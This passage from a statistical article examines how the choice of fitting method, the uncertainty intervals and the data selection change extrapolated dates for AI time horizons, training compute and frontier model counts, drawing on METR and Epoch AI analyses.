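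Leaving out models also changes the forecast dates. The five-model series has no data between March 2023 and February 2025, and the log fit is a straight line across that gap. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, whereas the line gives 23 minutes for that date. Including GPT-4o shortens the log fit's doubling time from 151 to 137 days and moves its threshold date from 26 December to early November 2027, about the same change as switching from a log fit to a direct fit. The direct fit's date moves less, to 12 October, which leaves the two dates three weeks apart. METR's log fit to its fuller set of models since 2023 has a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161, so both 151 and 137 are plausible.

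### A later model as a check

Claude Opus 4.6, which Epoch AI lists as released on 5 February 2026, came out after all the models used in the fits. METR puts its time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes), which was the longest METR had measured by late March 2026 and much longer than all three fits had predicted.

| Fit | Prediction for 5 February 2026 | Date the curve reaches 719 minutes |
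|---|---|---|
| Direct fit | 467 minutes | 5 May 2026 |
| Log fit, five models | 424 minutes | 31 May 2026 |
| Log fit with GPT-2 | 314 minutes | 18 September 2026 |

The direct fit came closest but was still three months late. The log fit with GPT-2 was more than seven months late and predicted less than half the measured value.

The comparison is not strictly like for like, because METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, after publishing the five horizons used for the fits. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Applying it to the fitted data as well would probably lower the predictions and increase their error.

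A single model also cannot show which method is better, and Claude Opus 4.6 is an especially poor test because its measured horizon depends heavily on which tasks are included. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the model's horizon drops by 40%, to 431 minutes (7 hours 11 minutes), while most other models' horizons change by only 5 to 10%. The drop comes almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. Leaving those tasks out would still have been reasonable, and compared with 431 minutes, the five-model log fit is only 2% too low and the direct fit 8% too high. METR also tried correcting for errors in its estimates of how long the tasks take people, which gives 458 minutes (7 hours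 38 minutes) and makes the direct fit closer again.

The two methods differ more after refitting with Claude Opus 4.6 included than they do in their predictions. With the model's horizon at 719 minutes, the log fit's threshold date moves ten weeks earlier, from 26 December to 19 October 2027. The direct fit's doubling time drops from 143 days to 93, and its date moves nine months earlier, from 1 November 2027 to 31 January 2027. With a horizon of 431 minutes instead, and the other five values unchanged, the log fit gives 24 December 2027 and the direct fit 31 December 2027. Whether to count the public tasks for this one model therefore changes the log fit's date by about nine weeks and the direct fit's by about eleven months.

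## The uncertainty of an extrapolated date

Adding a sixth model to the five-model series moved the log fit's forecast date by ten weeks and the direct fit's by nine months. A forecast date therefore needs an error bar. Its width depends on the fitting method, the distance to the threshold and the analyst's assumptions about the scatter.

### A ratio of two estimates

The threshold date, t* = (ln Y − a)/b, is a ratio of two estimates. An error in b tilts the line around the centre of the data, so its effect on the date grows with the distance to the threshold. The effect is also asymmetric. In the five-model log fit, the line passes through 70 minutes at the average release date, in January 2025, and reaches 167 hours 2.96 years later. A true growth rate 20% higher would bring that date forward by six months, while one 20% lower would delay it by nine months.

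The usual way to get a standard error for a ratio is the delta method, which replaces the ratio with a linear approximation around the estimates:

Var(t*) ≈ [Var(a) + 2t*·Cov(a, b) + t*²·Var(b)]/b²

For a log fit to n points this reduces to

SE(t*) ≈ (s/b)·√(1/n + (t* − t̄)²/Σ(t − t̄)²)

where s is the standard deviation of the residuals, calculated with n − 2 in the denominator. In the example, s is √(0.175/3), or 0.241, and the standard error of b is 0.241/√4.515, or 0.114. The date for 167 hours then has a standard error of 0.21 years, or 77 days, and the uncertain slope accounts for nine tenths of the variance.

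Fitting two parameters to five points leaves three degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is 26 December 2027 plus or minus 245 days, or late April 2027 to late August 2028. It is symmetric because the linear approximation ignores the skew in the ratio's distribution.

### Fieller's interval

The statistician E. C. Fieller found an exact solution for normally distributed errors. Instead of attaching an error to t*, his method tests every possible date t and keeps those at which the fitted line is statistically compatible with the threshold:

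(ln Y − a − bt)² ≤ q²s²·(1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here q is the multiplier, 3.18 in the example. On a chart, the interval is the stretch of the horizontal line at 167 hours that lies inside the confidence band around the trend. Solving the quadratic gives an interval from 6 June 2027 to 31 October 2028, or from 29 weeks before the central date to 44 weeks after it.

| Threshold | Log fit's date | Standard error (delta method) | 95% Fieller interval |
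|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | February 2027 | 57 days | September 2026 to October 2027 |
| 167 hours | December 2027 | 77 days | June 2027 to October 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | June 2029 | 112 days | August 2028 to September 2030 |

Lye and Hirschberg explain in *Ratios of Parameters* that Fieller's interval has two finite ends only if the slope b differs significantly from zero at the chosen level. If the data are consistent with a flat trend, the curve may never reach the threshold, so the interval has no upper end. For a 95% interval to be finite, b must be more than q times its standard error. The five-model slope is nearly 15 standard errors from zero, so its interval is finite.

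This can happen even when the fit looks close on a chart. A log fit to only the last three models (o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) leaves residuals of about 5% or less and gives mid-January 2028, close to the five-model date. But three points leave one degree of freedom, for which q is 12.7, and the slope is only 11.2 standard errors from zero. The 95% Fieller set therefore contains every date from late September 2026 onwards. It also contains every date before spring 2007, because a falling line would have passed through 167 hours in the past. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) calls this the "exclusive unbounded" case. In its "completely unbounded" case, the set contains all dates, because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be distinguished from zero.

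The delta method gives the three-model fit a finite interval, from April 2025 to October 2030, but this interval is misleading. Von Luxburg and Franz cite several proofs that any method for ratios that always produces finite intervals can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. They also note that the ratio of two normally distributed estimates has no mean, because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. A forecaster who simulates many possible dates should therefore report the median and percentiles, since the average may not converge however many dates are simulated.

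### The direct fit's error bar

The residuals of the direct fit have a standard deviation of √(1,321/3), or about 21 minutes. The standard formula for nonlinear least squares then gives standard errors of about 0.226 for b and about 98 days for the date. The standard error for b is twice the log fit's. Fieller's method, applied to the same approximation, gives an interval from late March 2027 to early April 2029.

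One reason for the wider interval is that the direct fit uses less of the data. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted points would be worth as much as the unequally weighted ones:

(Σw)²/Σw²

The effective number of data points equals n when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single point has all the weight. Weighting the five models by the squares of their observed horizons gives an effective number of about 2.2.

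Even 98 days is too small, because the formula assumes additive noise, which is implausible for horizons that range from 3.5 to 320 minutes. If the scatter is instead multiplicative, with the log fit's standard deviation of 0.24, each model's error is proportional to its horizon. Carrying these errors through the direct fit's weights gives, to a first approximation, a standard error of about 0.51 for b and about eight months for the date. Under this more plausible noise model, the direct fit's date is about three times as uncertain as the log fit's, although fitting software would report 98 days for the direct fit and 77 for the log fit.

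### The trend and the next model

All the intervals so far describe the trend line. A confidence interval covers the uncertainty about where the line runs, and it shrinks as data accumulate. A prediction interval covers where a single new model will fall, so it also includes that model's own scatter around the line, which more data will not remove. For a log fit, the prediction interval has an extra 1 under the square root:

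s·√(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(t − t̄)²)

The five-model log fit predicted 424 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 at its release in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the trend was 253 to 711 minutes, and the prediction interval for a single model was 168 to 1,071. METR measured 719 minutes, which is just outside the confidence interval but well inside the prediction interval. Someone who mistook the confidence interval for a prediction interval would have concluded from this ordinary result that the trend had broken.

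The same change widens the range of dates. The trend itself is estimated to reach 167 hours between June 2027 and October 2028, but a new model with that horizon would be compatible with the fit if it came out any time from mid-April 2027 to late December 2028. When many models are released around the trend, the first to reach 167 hours will probably lie above the trend, so it will tend to arrive before the trend's date, unless the series already consists only of record holders.

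A direct fit does not give a sensible prediction interval here. Its noise model has the same 21-minute spread at every horizon length, which implies that models with horizons near 167 hours will scatter around the curve by only 0.2%.

### Bootstrapping over models

A bootstrap avoids these formulas. The analyst draws n models at random from the n in the data, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the curve and records the threshold date. After hundreds or thousands of repeats, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded dates form a 95% interval, which is lopsided if the dates are. Epoch AI used 500 resamples in one analysis of training compute and found growth of 4.17× a year, with 80% of the resamples between 3.74× and 4.62×. At those rates, a thousandfold increase would take 4.8 years, with a range of 4.5 to 5.2 years.

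With few models, the result depends on which ones a resample happens to omit. Each of the five models is missing from a third of all resamples (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Leaving them out one at a time gives these dates for 167 hours:

| Model left out | Log fit | Direct fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | late December 2027 | early November 2027 |
| GPT-4 | late June 2027 | early November 2027 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | late November 2027 | late February 2028 |
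| o3 | early January 2028 | late September 2027 |
| GPT-5 | late January 2028 | late September 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | early January 2028 | late March 2027 |

In the log fit, GPT-4 is the only model whose omission moves the date much, so a bootstrap mixes two groups of dates. Two thirds of the resamples contain GPT-4 and give fairly similar dates. The rest contain only the other four models, which were released within nine months of each other, and give mostly earlier, more scattered dates. In the direct fit, omitting GPT-4 doesn't change the date, but omitting Claude Opus 4.5 moves it by seven months, and the dates in the column span eleven months.

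Some resamples are hardly usable. About 1% contain only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which came out seven weeks apart, and a line through those two reaches 167 hours in March 2026. A few contain one model five times, so they have no slope. Such cases have little effect on the percentiles, but the interval is still rough because the bootstrap can only recombine the same five points. The bootstrap also ignores the error in each measured horizon. Kwa and colleagues resample tasks and runs instead of models, which covers measurement error but not the scatter of models around the trend.

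### When two trends cross

Some forecasts ask when one curve will meet another. The date is then

t* = (a₂ − a₁)/(b₁ − b₂)

and the denominator is the difference between two growth rates, which may be small even when both rates are large.

Epoch AI's preview page *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, for example, estimates when training runs for leading language models would last a full year. Training compute for these models has grown 4.8× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4.1 to 5.6), partly because runs have become longer. Epoch AI calculated that the compute each model's hardware could have supplied in a year grows only 3.2× a year (2.3 to 4.3). It resampled the data, refitted both log-linear trends each time and recorded the date when they met. The central estimate is March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030.

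The growth rates b are 1.57 and 1.16, so the denominator is only 0.41. A 10% error in the level of either curve therefore moves the crossing by almost three months, while the same error in the compute trend would move the date it reaches a fixed threshold by about three weeks. The intervals for the two growth rates also overlap. If their errors were independent, the rates would differ by about 1.9 standard errors, enough for a finite Fieller interval at 90% confidence but not at 95%. The trends share models, so their errors may partly cancel, which would make the crossing date more certain than this. In any resample where the growth rates switch order, the formula gives a crossing date in the past, and the analyst has to count it as "never" rather than as an early date. The page's overview gives a much wider interval, 2026 to 2036, for the same one-year limit and does not explain the difference.

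The analysis on Epoch AI's main website has a central date of May 2027 for training runs reaching their economic limit, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. It fits the length of training runs directly, which grows 1.4× a year in 38 models, and compares it with a calculated limit of 8.6 months (6.1 to 14.2), beyond which a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Each resample draws both a trend and a limit. Because b is only 0.34, raising the limit from 8.6 months to 14.2 delays the crossing by a year and a half, even if the trend is exactly right. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* argues that two assumptions behind Epoch AI's model of the limit are false, though its author still expects an upper bound of about a year to hold roughly. A limit of twelve months would move the central date to about May 2028.

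### When deviations persist

The regression formulas above assume that each point's deviation from the trend is independent of the others, so that if one model is above the line, the next is as likely to fall below it as above it. But in technology, deviations often carry over from one model to the next. Developers can reuse a new training method that lifted one model above the trend, and a chip shortage can hold back a whole generation.

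If shocks persist completely, the logarithm follows a random walk with drift:

ln y(t) = ln y(t − 1) + μ + shock

where μ is the average growth per period. Each shock changes the level for good, and the series has no fixed line to return to. A regression through such data still finds a slope and still looks convincing, because a wandering series stays close to some line over a short period.

*Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) shows that when the data follow a random walk, the reported standard error of the regression slope is too small by a factor of the order of √T, where T is the number of observations. In simulations of such series over 100 periods, with growth of 2.5% per period and shocks of 5%, the regression gave an average standard error of 0.043 percentage points for the growth rate, but the estimates varied by 0.515 points,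 twelve times as much. When the deviations from the trend were independent, a random-walk model gave a standard error ten times too large.

Forecasting from a random walk is simple. The best estimate of μ is the average change, and since all the intermediate values cancel, it equals

(ln y(last) − ln y(first))/m

where m is the number of changes. Only the two end points affect the growth rate. The forecast also starts from the latest observation, not from a fitted curve, because a random walk gives no reason to expect a return to trend. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the variance of a forecast h years ahead is

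K²·(h + h²/m)

The first term comes from accumulated future shocks and would remain even if the analyst knew μ exactly. The second comes from the error in estimating μ.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. From each past year, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using growth estimated from the previous six years of data, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs. The errors grew with the forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The predicted errors matched the actual ones when the formula allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next year's change, with a coefficient of 0.63. The match is partly a result of choosing that coefficient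 to fit the errors, although a single value worked for all 20 distances.

They also found that using more years of history reduced the errors, which suggests that growth rates in these series were fairly stable. The pattern was similar in windows of up to 35 yearly changes, although only five technologies had records long enough for the longest window. At the longest forecast horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast. The random walk forecast better on average than a regression on time, especially at short horizons. Replacing time with cumulative production as the explanatory variable may not help much. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on the two variables mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

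Extrapolated dates are very uncertain when growth is slow relative to the shocks. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimate that the log of the price falls by 0.10 a year, with K at 0.15. At that rate the price should halve in seven years, but their full formula implies a standard deviation of 0.58 for the log price by then, which is nearly six years of progress.

For the five AI models, the random walk's central date for a horizon of 167 hours is 16 December 2027, only ten days before the log fit's. The forecast starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and applies the average growth since GPT-4, which is 1.673 a year in natural log units. But it depends more on the newest model than the log fit does. Raising the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by 10% brings the random walk's date forward by 36 days, compared with 16 for the log fit and 77 for the direct fit.

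Scaling the shocks to the uneven gaps between releases gives K of about 0.75 and a standard deviation of roughly ten months for the date, four times the log fit's standard error of 77 days. Most of that spread comes from the seven weeks between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, when the measured horizon doubled. Without o3, the standard deviation is about eight months. METR's interval for each model spans a factor of about three to four, so some of the jump is probably measurement error, which does not accumulate as a true shock does. The uncertainty is therefore probably less than ten months, but more than 77 days if any of the deviations last. A model with both kinds of noise would give a figure in between, but five points are too few to estimate how much of the scatter comes from each.

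## Fits to training compute and parameter counts

Five time horizons are too few to show how points scatter around a trend, but records of model size and training compute cover hundreds of AI models. These records also span many more orders of magnitude, so the choice of fitting method matters more.

### The Altair trend lines

*Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a 2021 Epoch AI post by Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón, compiled the parameter counts of 139 machine-learning systems dating back to 1952. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and their count is a common measure of its size. The post's charts showed exponential trend lines for separate fields, such as language and games. A reader commented that some lines, especially the one for games, did not look like the best fits. These lines seemed to follow the largest recent models, and the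 reader guessed that the software measured errors in parameter counts instead of in their logarithms.

The authors agreed with the reader. They had drawn the lines with Altair, a Python plotting library, and replied that by default it fits an exponential by least squares instead of fitting a straight line to the logs. They had not chosen this method deliberately. They later replaced the charts and revised the growth rates they had estimated by eye.

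The post does not record the figures it replaced, so the size of the correction is unknown. The current text also gives two different ranges for the doubling time of language models since 2016–2018, 3 to 5 months in one place and 4 to 8 months in two others. One of these ranges may be left over from before the correction. A hundredfold increase takes 20 months at the shortest doubling time and 53 months at the longest. Both ranges support the post's claim that language models began to grow faster, because their earlier doubling time was about a year and a half.

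The authors' explanation of the error was probably not quite right. Altair leaves the calculation to another charting system, Vega. The documentation page Vega's *Regression Transform* gives the exponential curve as y = a·exp(bx) and names ordinary least squares as the method for every curve it offers. Altair's *Regression* repeats the wording, which could describe either a log fit or a direct fit. Vega's code is more specific. According to Socket's *vega-statistics*, a listing of the changes in version 1.4.0 of Vega's statistics package, the exponential regression takes the logarithm of each y but weights each point by y itself. It therefore minimises

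Σ y·(ln y − a − bt)²

Vega's method is a weighted log fit, about halfway between an ordinary log fit and a direct fit. It gives a model with 100 billion parameters as much weight as a thousand models with 100 million parameters each. A direct fit behaves as if it weighted the points by ŷ², so it would give the larger model as much weight as a million of the smaller ones. If the version of Vega behind Altair in 2021 used the same weighted log fit, the reader's complaint was correct, but the fit was not a direct one.

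For the five METR models, this weighting gave a date about ten weeks earlier than the log fit. Vega also calculates R², the share of variance that the curve explains, from the original values. Comparing Vega's fit with an ordinary log fit by this R² may therefore favor whichever curve passes closer to the few largest models.

### Why a direct fit is of little use for compute

The problem is worse for training compute. Grok 4 took about 25 times as much compute to train as GPT-4, so the squared values differ by a factor of 625. The table shows how three methods would weight four large models. For the direct fit, it uses the squares of the observed values. Gemini Ultra is a Google DeepMind model from December 2023.

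| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Log fit | Log fit weighted by y | Direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3×10^23 | 25% | 0.05% | 0.00004% |
| GPT-4 | 2×10^25 | 25% | 3.5% | 0.16% |
| Gemini Ultra | 5×10^25 | 25% | 8.8% | 0.99% |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 25% | 87.7% | 98.9% |

The effective number of data points is 4 for the log fit, 1.3 for the fit weighted by y and 1.02 for the direct fit. In the direct fit, one point has about 99% of the weight. An exponential curve has two parameters, so the direct fit has to estimate its slope almost entirely from the remaining 1%. Compute figures are also rough estimates, and a 4% error in Grok 4's figure would equal all the compute used to train GPT-4.

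If a series goes back to 2010 and spans ten orders of magnitude, its squared values span twenty. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits, so the squared residuals of the earliest models usually disappear in rounding when the software adds them up.

### How Epoch AI estimates the trend

A second comment on the parameter post suggested keeping only the models that set a size record. A co-author agreed that this would be useful, but warned that a single early outlier can completely change the trend among record holders. A record far above the trend also leaves out the ordinary progress that follows it, because later models don't enter the series until one beats the record.

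In its 2024 analysis of training compute, Epoch AI used a looser rule. The procedure had four steps:

1. Start from a database of notable models. A model qualifies if it is highly cited, sets a new state of the art on a recognised benchmark, has historical importance or has significant use.
2. For the frontier series, keep the models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out.
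3. Fit an exponential trend to their compute by release date.
4. Refit the trend to 1,000 bootstrap samples to get intervals.

The analysis reports mean squared errors of about 0.4 to 3.3. If the errors were measured in FLOP, their squares would be around 10^50, so the fits must be on a log scale. An earlier Epoch AI projection, from 2022, gives the formula for the same method, ordinary least squares on the logarithm of compute.

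Epoch AI tried cut-offs from the top one to the top twenty and found that the growth rate stayed fairly stable. Other choices about which models and years to include had much larger effects. The last column of the table shows how long a thousandfold increase takes at each growth rate.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Years to grow 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7 to 4.6) | 4.9 |
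| All notable models | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2× (2.7 to 3.8) | 5.9 |
| Top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) | 4.1 |
| Top ten | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9× (5.9 to 8.0) | 3.6 |
| Top ten, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) | 4.8 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4 to 12.2) | 3.1 |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1 to 7.3) | 4.3 |

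All of these rates come from the same database and the same kind of fit, yet the time for a thousandfold increase ranges from three years to nearly six. Language models grew fastest because they started small and caught up with the largest models in other fields around 2020. Their rate of 9.5× a year includes that one-off catch-up, so extrapolating it would be a mistake.

Epoch AI recommends summarising recent growth in training compute as 4 to 5× a year. As a check, it projected the compute of later models from GPT-3. For March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, growth of 4× a year gives 1×10^25 FLOP and 5× gives 3×10^25, compared with an estimate of 2×10^25 for GPT-4. For Gemini Ultra, the two rates give 4×10^25 and 8×10^25, compared with an estimate of 5×10^25. But the data behind the 4 to 5× figure include both models, so this isn't an independent test. With only the data up to June 2020, a forecaster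 could have chosen a growth rate of 3.2× or 6.9× a year, which would have put GPT-4 at 8×10^24 or 7×10^25 FLOP.

More recent figures are similar. Epoch AI's 2025 projection of model counts, for example, assumes 4.6× a year.

### Tests for a speed-up, a break and a hyperbola

Epoch AI also tested whether a single exponential was the right shape by comparing it with three alternatives. In a kinked trend, the growth rate changes at some date. In a broken trend, the level can jump as well. In a hyperbola, the growth rate keeps rising. Epoch AI used software to choose the break date for the kinked and broken trends, requiring at least ten models on each side.

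The comparison used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better. The table gives each shape's BIC minus that of the simple exponential, and the share of bootstrap samples in which the shape beat the simple exponential.

| Shape | All notable models | Top ten, without two AlphaGo systems |
|---|---|---|
| Kinked | +6.2 (42%) | −20.9 (100%) |
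| Broken | +9.5 (46%) | −19.2 (100%) |
| Hyperbola | +2.7 (24%) | +39.1 (0%) |

Across all notable models, none of the alternatives clearly improves on the simple exponential, but the data don't rule them out. All four shapes had almost the same error on held-out data, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not exclude an acceleration. For the top ten, there is strong evidence that the growth rate fell from around 2018.

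The size of the slowdown depends on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems whose training included huge numbers of simulated games. Including them makes growth before 2018 look faster and growth afterwards look slower, at 3.3× a year instead of 4.2×. Epoch AI reasonably left them out as unusual examples of machine learning, but this changes the growth rate b after 2018 by almost a fifth. The log fit does not reduce the influence of two points so far from the rest.

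Breaks near the end of the data are particularly hard to measure. In the kinked fit to all notable models, the 90% interval for the recent growth rate runs from 3.9× to more than 100,000× a year. In some bootstrap samples, the break falls as late as October 2023, which leaves only a few months of models for estimating the new slope.

A jump in level can also inflate the fitted growth rate. *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the parameter post, found a lasting jump of about one order of magnitude in parameter counts after 2020. If a series has evenly spaced points over T years and jumps tenfold in the middle, a single log fit overstates the growth rate b by 1.5·ln(10)/T. Over ten years, that is 0.35 a year, enough to make growth of 4× a year look like 5.6×.

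### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

The best-known early estimate gave much faster growth than any of these. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown by a factor of 11.5 a year. They described this as the doubling time of their chart's line of best fit, so it too came from an exponential trend. If growth had continued at that pace from GPT-3's level, the largest model in March 2023 would have taken nearly 3×10^26 FLOP to train, about fourteen times the estimate for GPT-4.

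Differences in the data can explain much of the gap between OpenAI's estimate and later ones. OpenAI fitted its trend to 15 systems, chosen because they were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. Epoch AI's 4.1× a year comes from hundreds of notable models of all sizes and includes six more years. When Epoch AI looked only at the top ten models up to June 2020, the rate rose to 6.9× a year, a doubling time of 4.3 months, which closes half of the gap in b. OpenAI's series also ended in 2018, just as growth at the frontier was slowing, and any series that stops there and includes the AlphaGo systems will have an especially steep slope.

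Starting the fit earlier has the opposite effect. OpenAI added older systems to its analysis in 2019 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. A single line fitted to the data from before and after 2012 would not have matched the growth rate in either period.

### From compute trends to dates

The 2022 projection by Epoch AI converted the trend into dates for very capable AI by comparing projected compute with the researcher Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, six estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative model. The log fit to models since 2010 gave a doubling time of about six months. Epoch AI did not expect spending to support that pace for long, so each of its simulations gradually returned to growth closer to Moore's law, with a doubling time of about 20 months. It assumed this slowdown would come after about 8 years (75% probability),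 12 years (20%) or 18 years (5%).

The central projection passes the median anchor, about 10^34.4 FLOP, in August 2046, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060. Starting from the projected 2025 level, compute would reach the anchor in about 2039 if it kept doubling every six months, and in about 2072 if it kept doubling every 20 months. The date therefore depends mainly on when growth slows, which a fit to data from the fast period cannot show.

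The projection put the largest model of 2025 at 8×10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2×10^25 to 1.4×10^26. This was about right for the start of the year, since the first known model above 10^26 FLOP came out in February. But Grok 4, released that July, used about six times the central estimate and more than three times the upper limit.

### From compute trends to model counts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework that the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

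Kumar and Manning began with the total compute available for AI. In the same notable-models database, the total used for training grew 6.3× a year from 2017 to 2023, faster than the 4.1× trend for individual models. The total follows the largest models closely because a sum in original units gives them most of the weight. In 2023, models within one order of magnitude of Gemini Ultra accounted for 90% of it. A separate forecast, based on chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips used for AI, put growth at 3.4× a year. Kumar and Manning gave this forecast three times the weight of the historical rate, which produced a median of 4.1× a year.

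That average depends on the scale used to compute it. Averaging the yearly growth factors gives 4.1×, while averaging their logarithms with the same weights gives 4.0×. After four years, the higher rate gives about 17% more compute.

Next, they assigned 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. To divide it among models of different sizes, they fitted a straight line on log axes to the share of each year's compute that went to models below a given size. The slope was about 1, so models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. Finally, they assumed the largest model would use between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

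| Threshold | Median number of models by end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold does not grow exponentially, even though compute does. With a slope of 1, each tenfold range of model sizes contains about the same number of new models, because its models are ten times as large as those in the range below and together receive ten times the compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is about 15 new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest model. The largest model's compute grows 4.1× a year, or 0.61 orders of magnitude, so roughly nine more models pass a fixed threshold each year than the year before. Their median forecast for 10^25 FLOP follows about this pattern, adding 22 models in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following years. An exponential fitted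 to the first two totals, 23 and 45, would reach about 340 by the end of 2028, twice their forecast.

An error in the growth rate affects the counts less than it affects compute. At 3.4× a year, the number of models added each year would grow by about eight, and at 6.3× by about twelve. The largest model's share is harder to estimate, because there are only about six yearly values and they range from roughly 10% to 50%. A low share means many more models near the frontier.

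Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and all the observed counts fell within its 90% intervals. They consider this strong support for the forecast, but they took the slope and the range of shares from the same years, so the check mainly shows that the model can reproduce its own data. The counts cover only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

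The shape of the curve matters more in the model counts that Epoch AI projected in 2025, because they also depend on the total number of notable models released each year. Exponential growth at 18% a year, the historical rate since 2010, gives 162 models with known compute in 2030. A straight line, which adds three or four models each year, gives 68 and fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better. Epoch AI still used the exponential for its median scenario and the straight line for its conservative one. For its aggressive scenario, it attributed the recent decline in the counts to delays in reporting, fitted only the years up to 2021 and projected 310 models.

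## Fits to task time horizons and benchmark scores

A time horizon is itself the result of a statistical fit, whereas analysts estimate training compute from facts about hardware and running time. METR therefore fits its trend to the results of an earlier fit, and a choice made in that earlier fit can change the trend's slope.

### From task results to a trend

METR fits the success curve separately for each AI model, using about eight attempts at each task. Kwa and colleagues model the chance of success as

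p = 1/(1 + exp(−β·(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), so a model whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon has a β of about 0.86. It should complete 12% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, and 88% of tasks a tenth as long.

Some tasks come in families of close variants. To stop a large family from dominating the curve, each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so nine variants together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

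The second fit, an ordinary log fit of h on release date, gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), or a growth rate b of 1.22 a year (1.05 to 1.52). The interval comes from a three-level bootstrap with 10,000 samples. Each sample draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks.

A log fit suits these data because the first stage already works with the logarithm of task length, which makes errors in h roughly proportional to h. Measurements of the newest models are noisier even in proportion to h. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The top is 13 times the bottom, compared with about four times for GPT-4. A log fit weighted by the precision of each measurement would therefore give Claude Opus 4.6 about a third of GPT-4's weight,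 whereas a direct fit would give it roughly 42,000 times GPT-4's weight.

### The one-month date

Kwa and colleagues' central estimate is that AI will reach a time horizon of one working month in mid-2029. Extrapolating from o3's measured horizon of 110 minutes, with a doubling every 207 days, gives December 2028. This date is earlier because o3 was well above the fitted line when it was released (p = 0.006), and the mid-2029 estimate extrapolates from the line.

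The paper's introduction gives a forecast range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, but its discussion gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. The range in the discussion is probably the intended one, since the extrapolation section describes the 80% interval as about two years wide. In a later note on the method's limits, METR gave 2030 as the date from the long-run trend.

To see what the date depends on, Kwa and colleagues altered their data at random 10,000 times for each of several sources of error. They resampled tasks, runs and models, added noise to the human completion times, and tried ten combinations of task weighting and regularisation (a penalty that restrains the fitted curves). Few of these changes made growth much slower than one doubling every eight months, which is why the interval is so narrow. The choice between weighted and ordinary least squares also mattered little, but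 both were fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, so the comparison doesn't show that a fit to the horizon itself would have given a similar result.

The period covered mattered far more. Fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 made the forecast date about two and a half years earlier, although that trend used only seven frontier models and the researchers had little confidence in it. The table compares this change with the effects of different definitions of a horizon. The last three rows assume that horizons still double every 207 days and differ only by a constant factor.

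| Choice | Effect on the one-month date |
|---|---|
| Weighted instead of ordinary least squares, both on logs | Little change |
| Only models from 2024 and 2025 | About 2.5 years earlier |
| 80% success instead of 50% (horizons about 5 times shorter) | 1.3 years later |
| Task lengths timed by a project's own maintainers instead of contractors (5 to 18 times shorter) | 1.3 to 2.4 years later |
| Visual computer use instead of software tasks (40 to 100 times shorter) | 3.0 to 3.8 years later |

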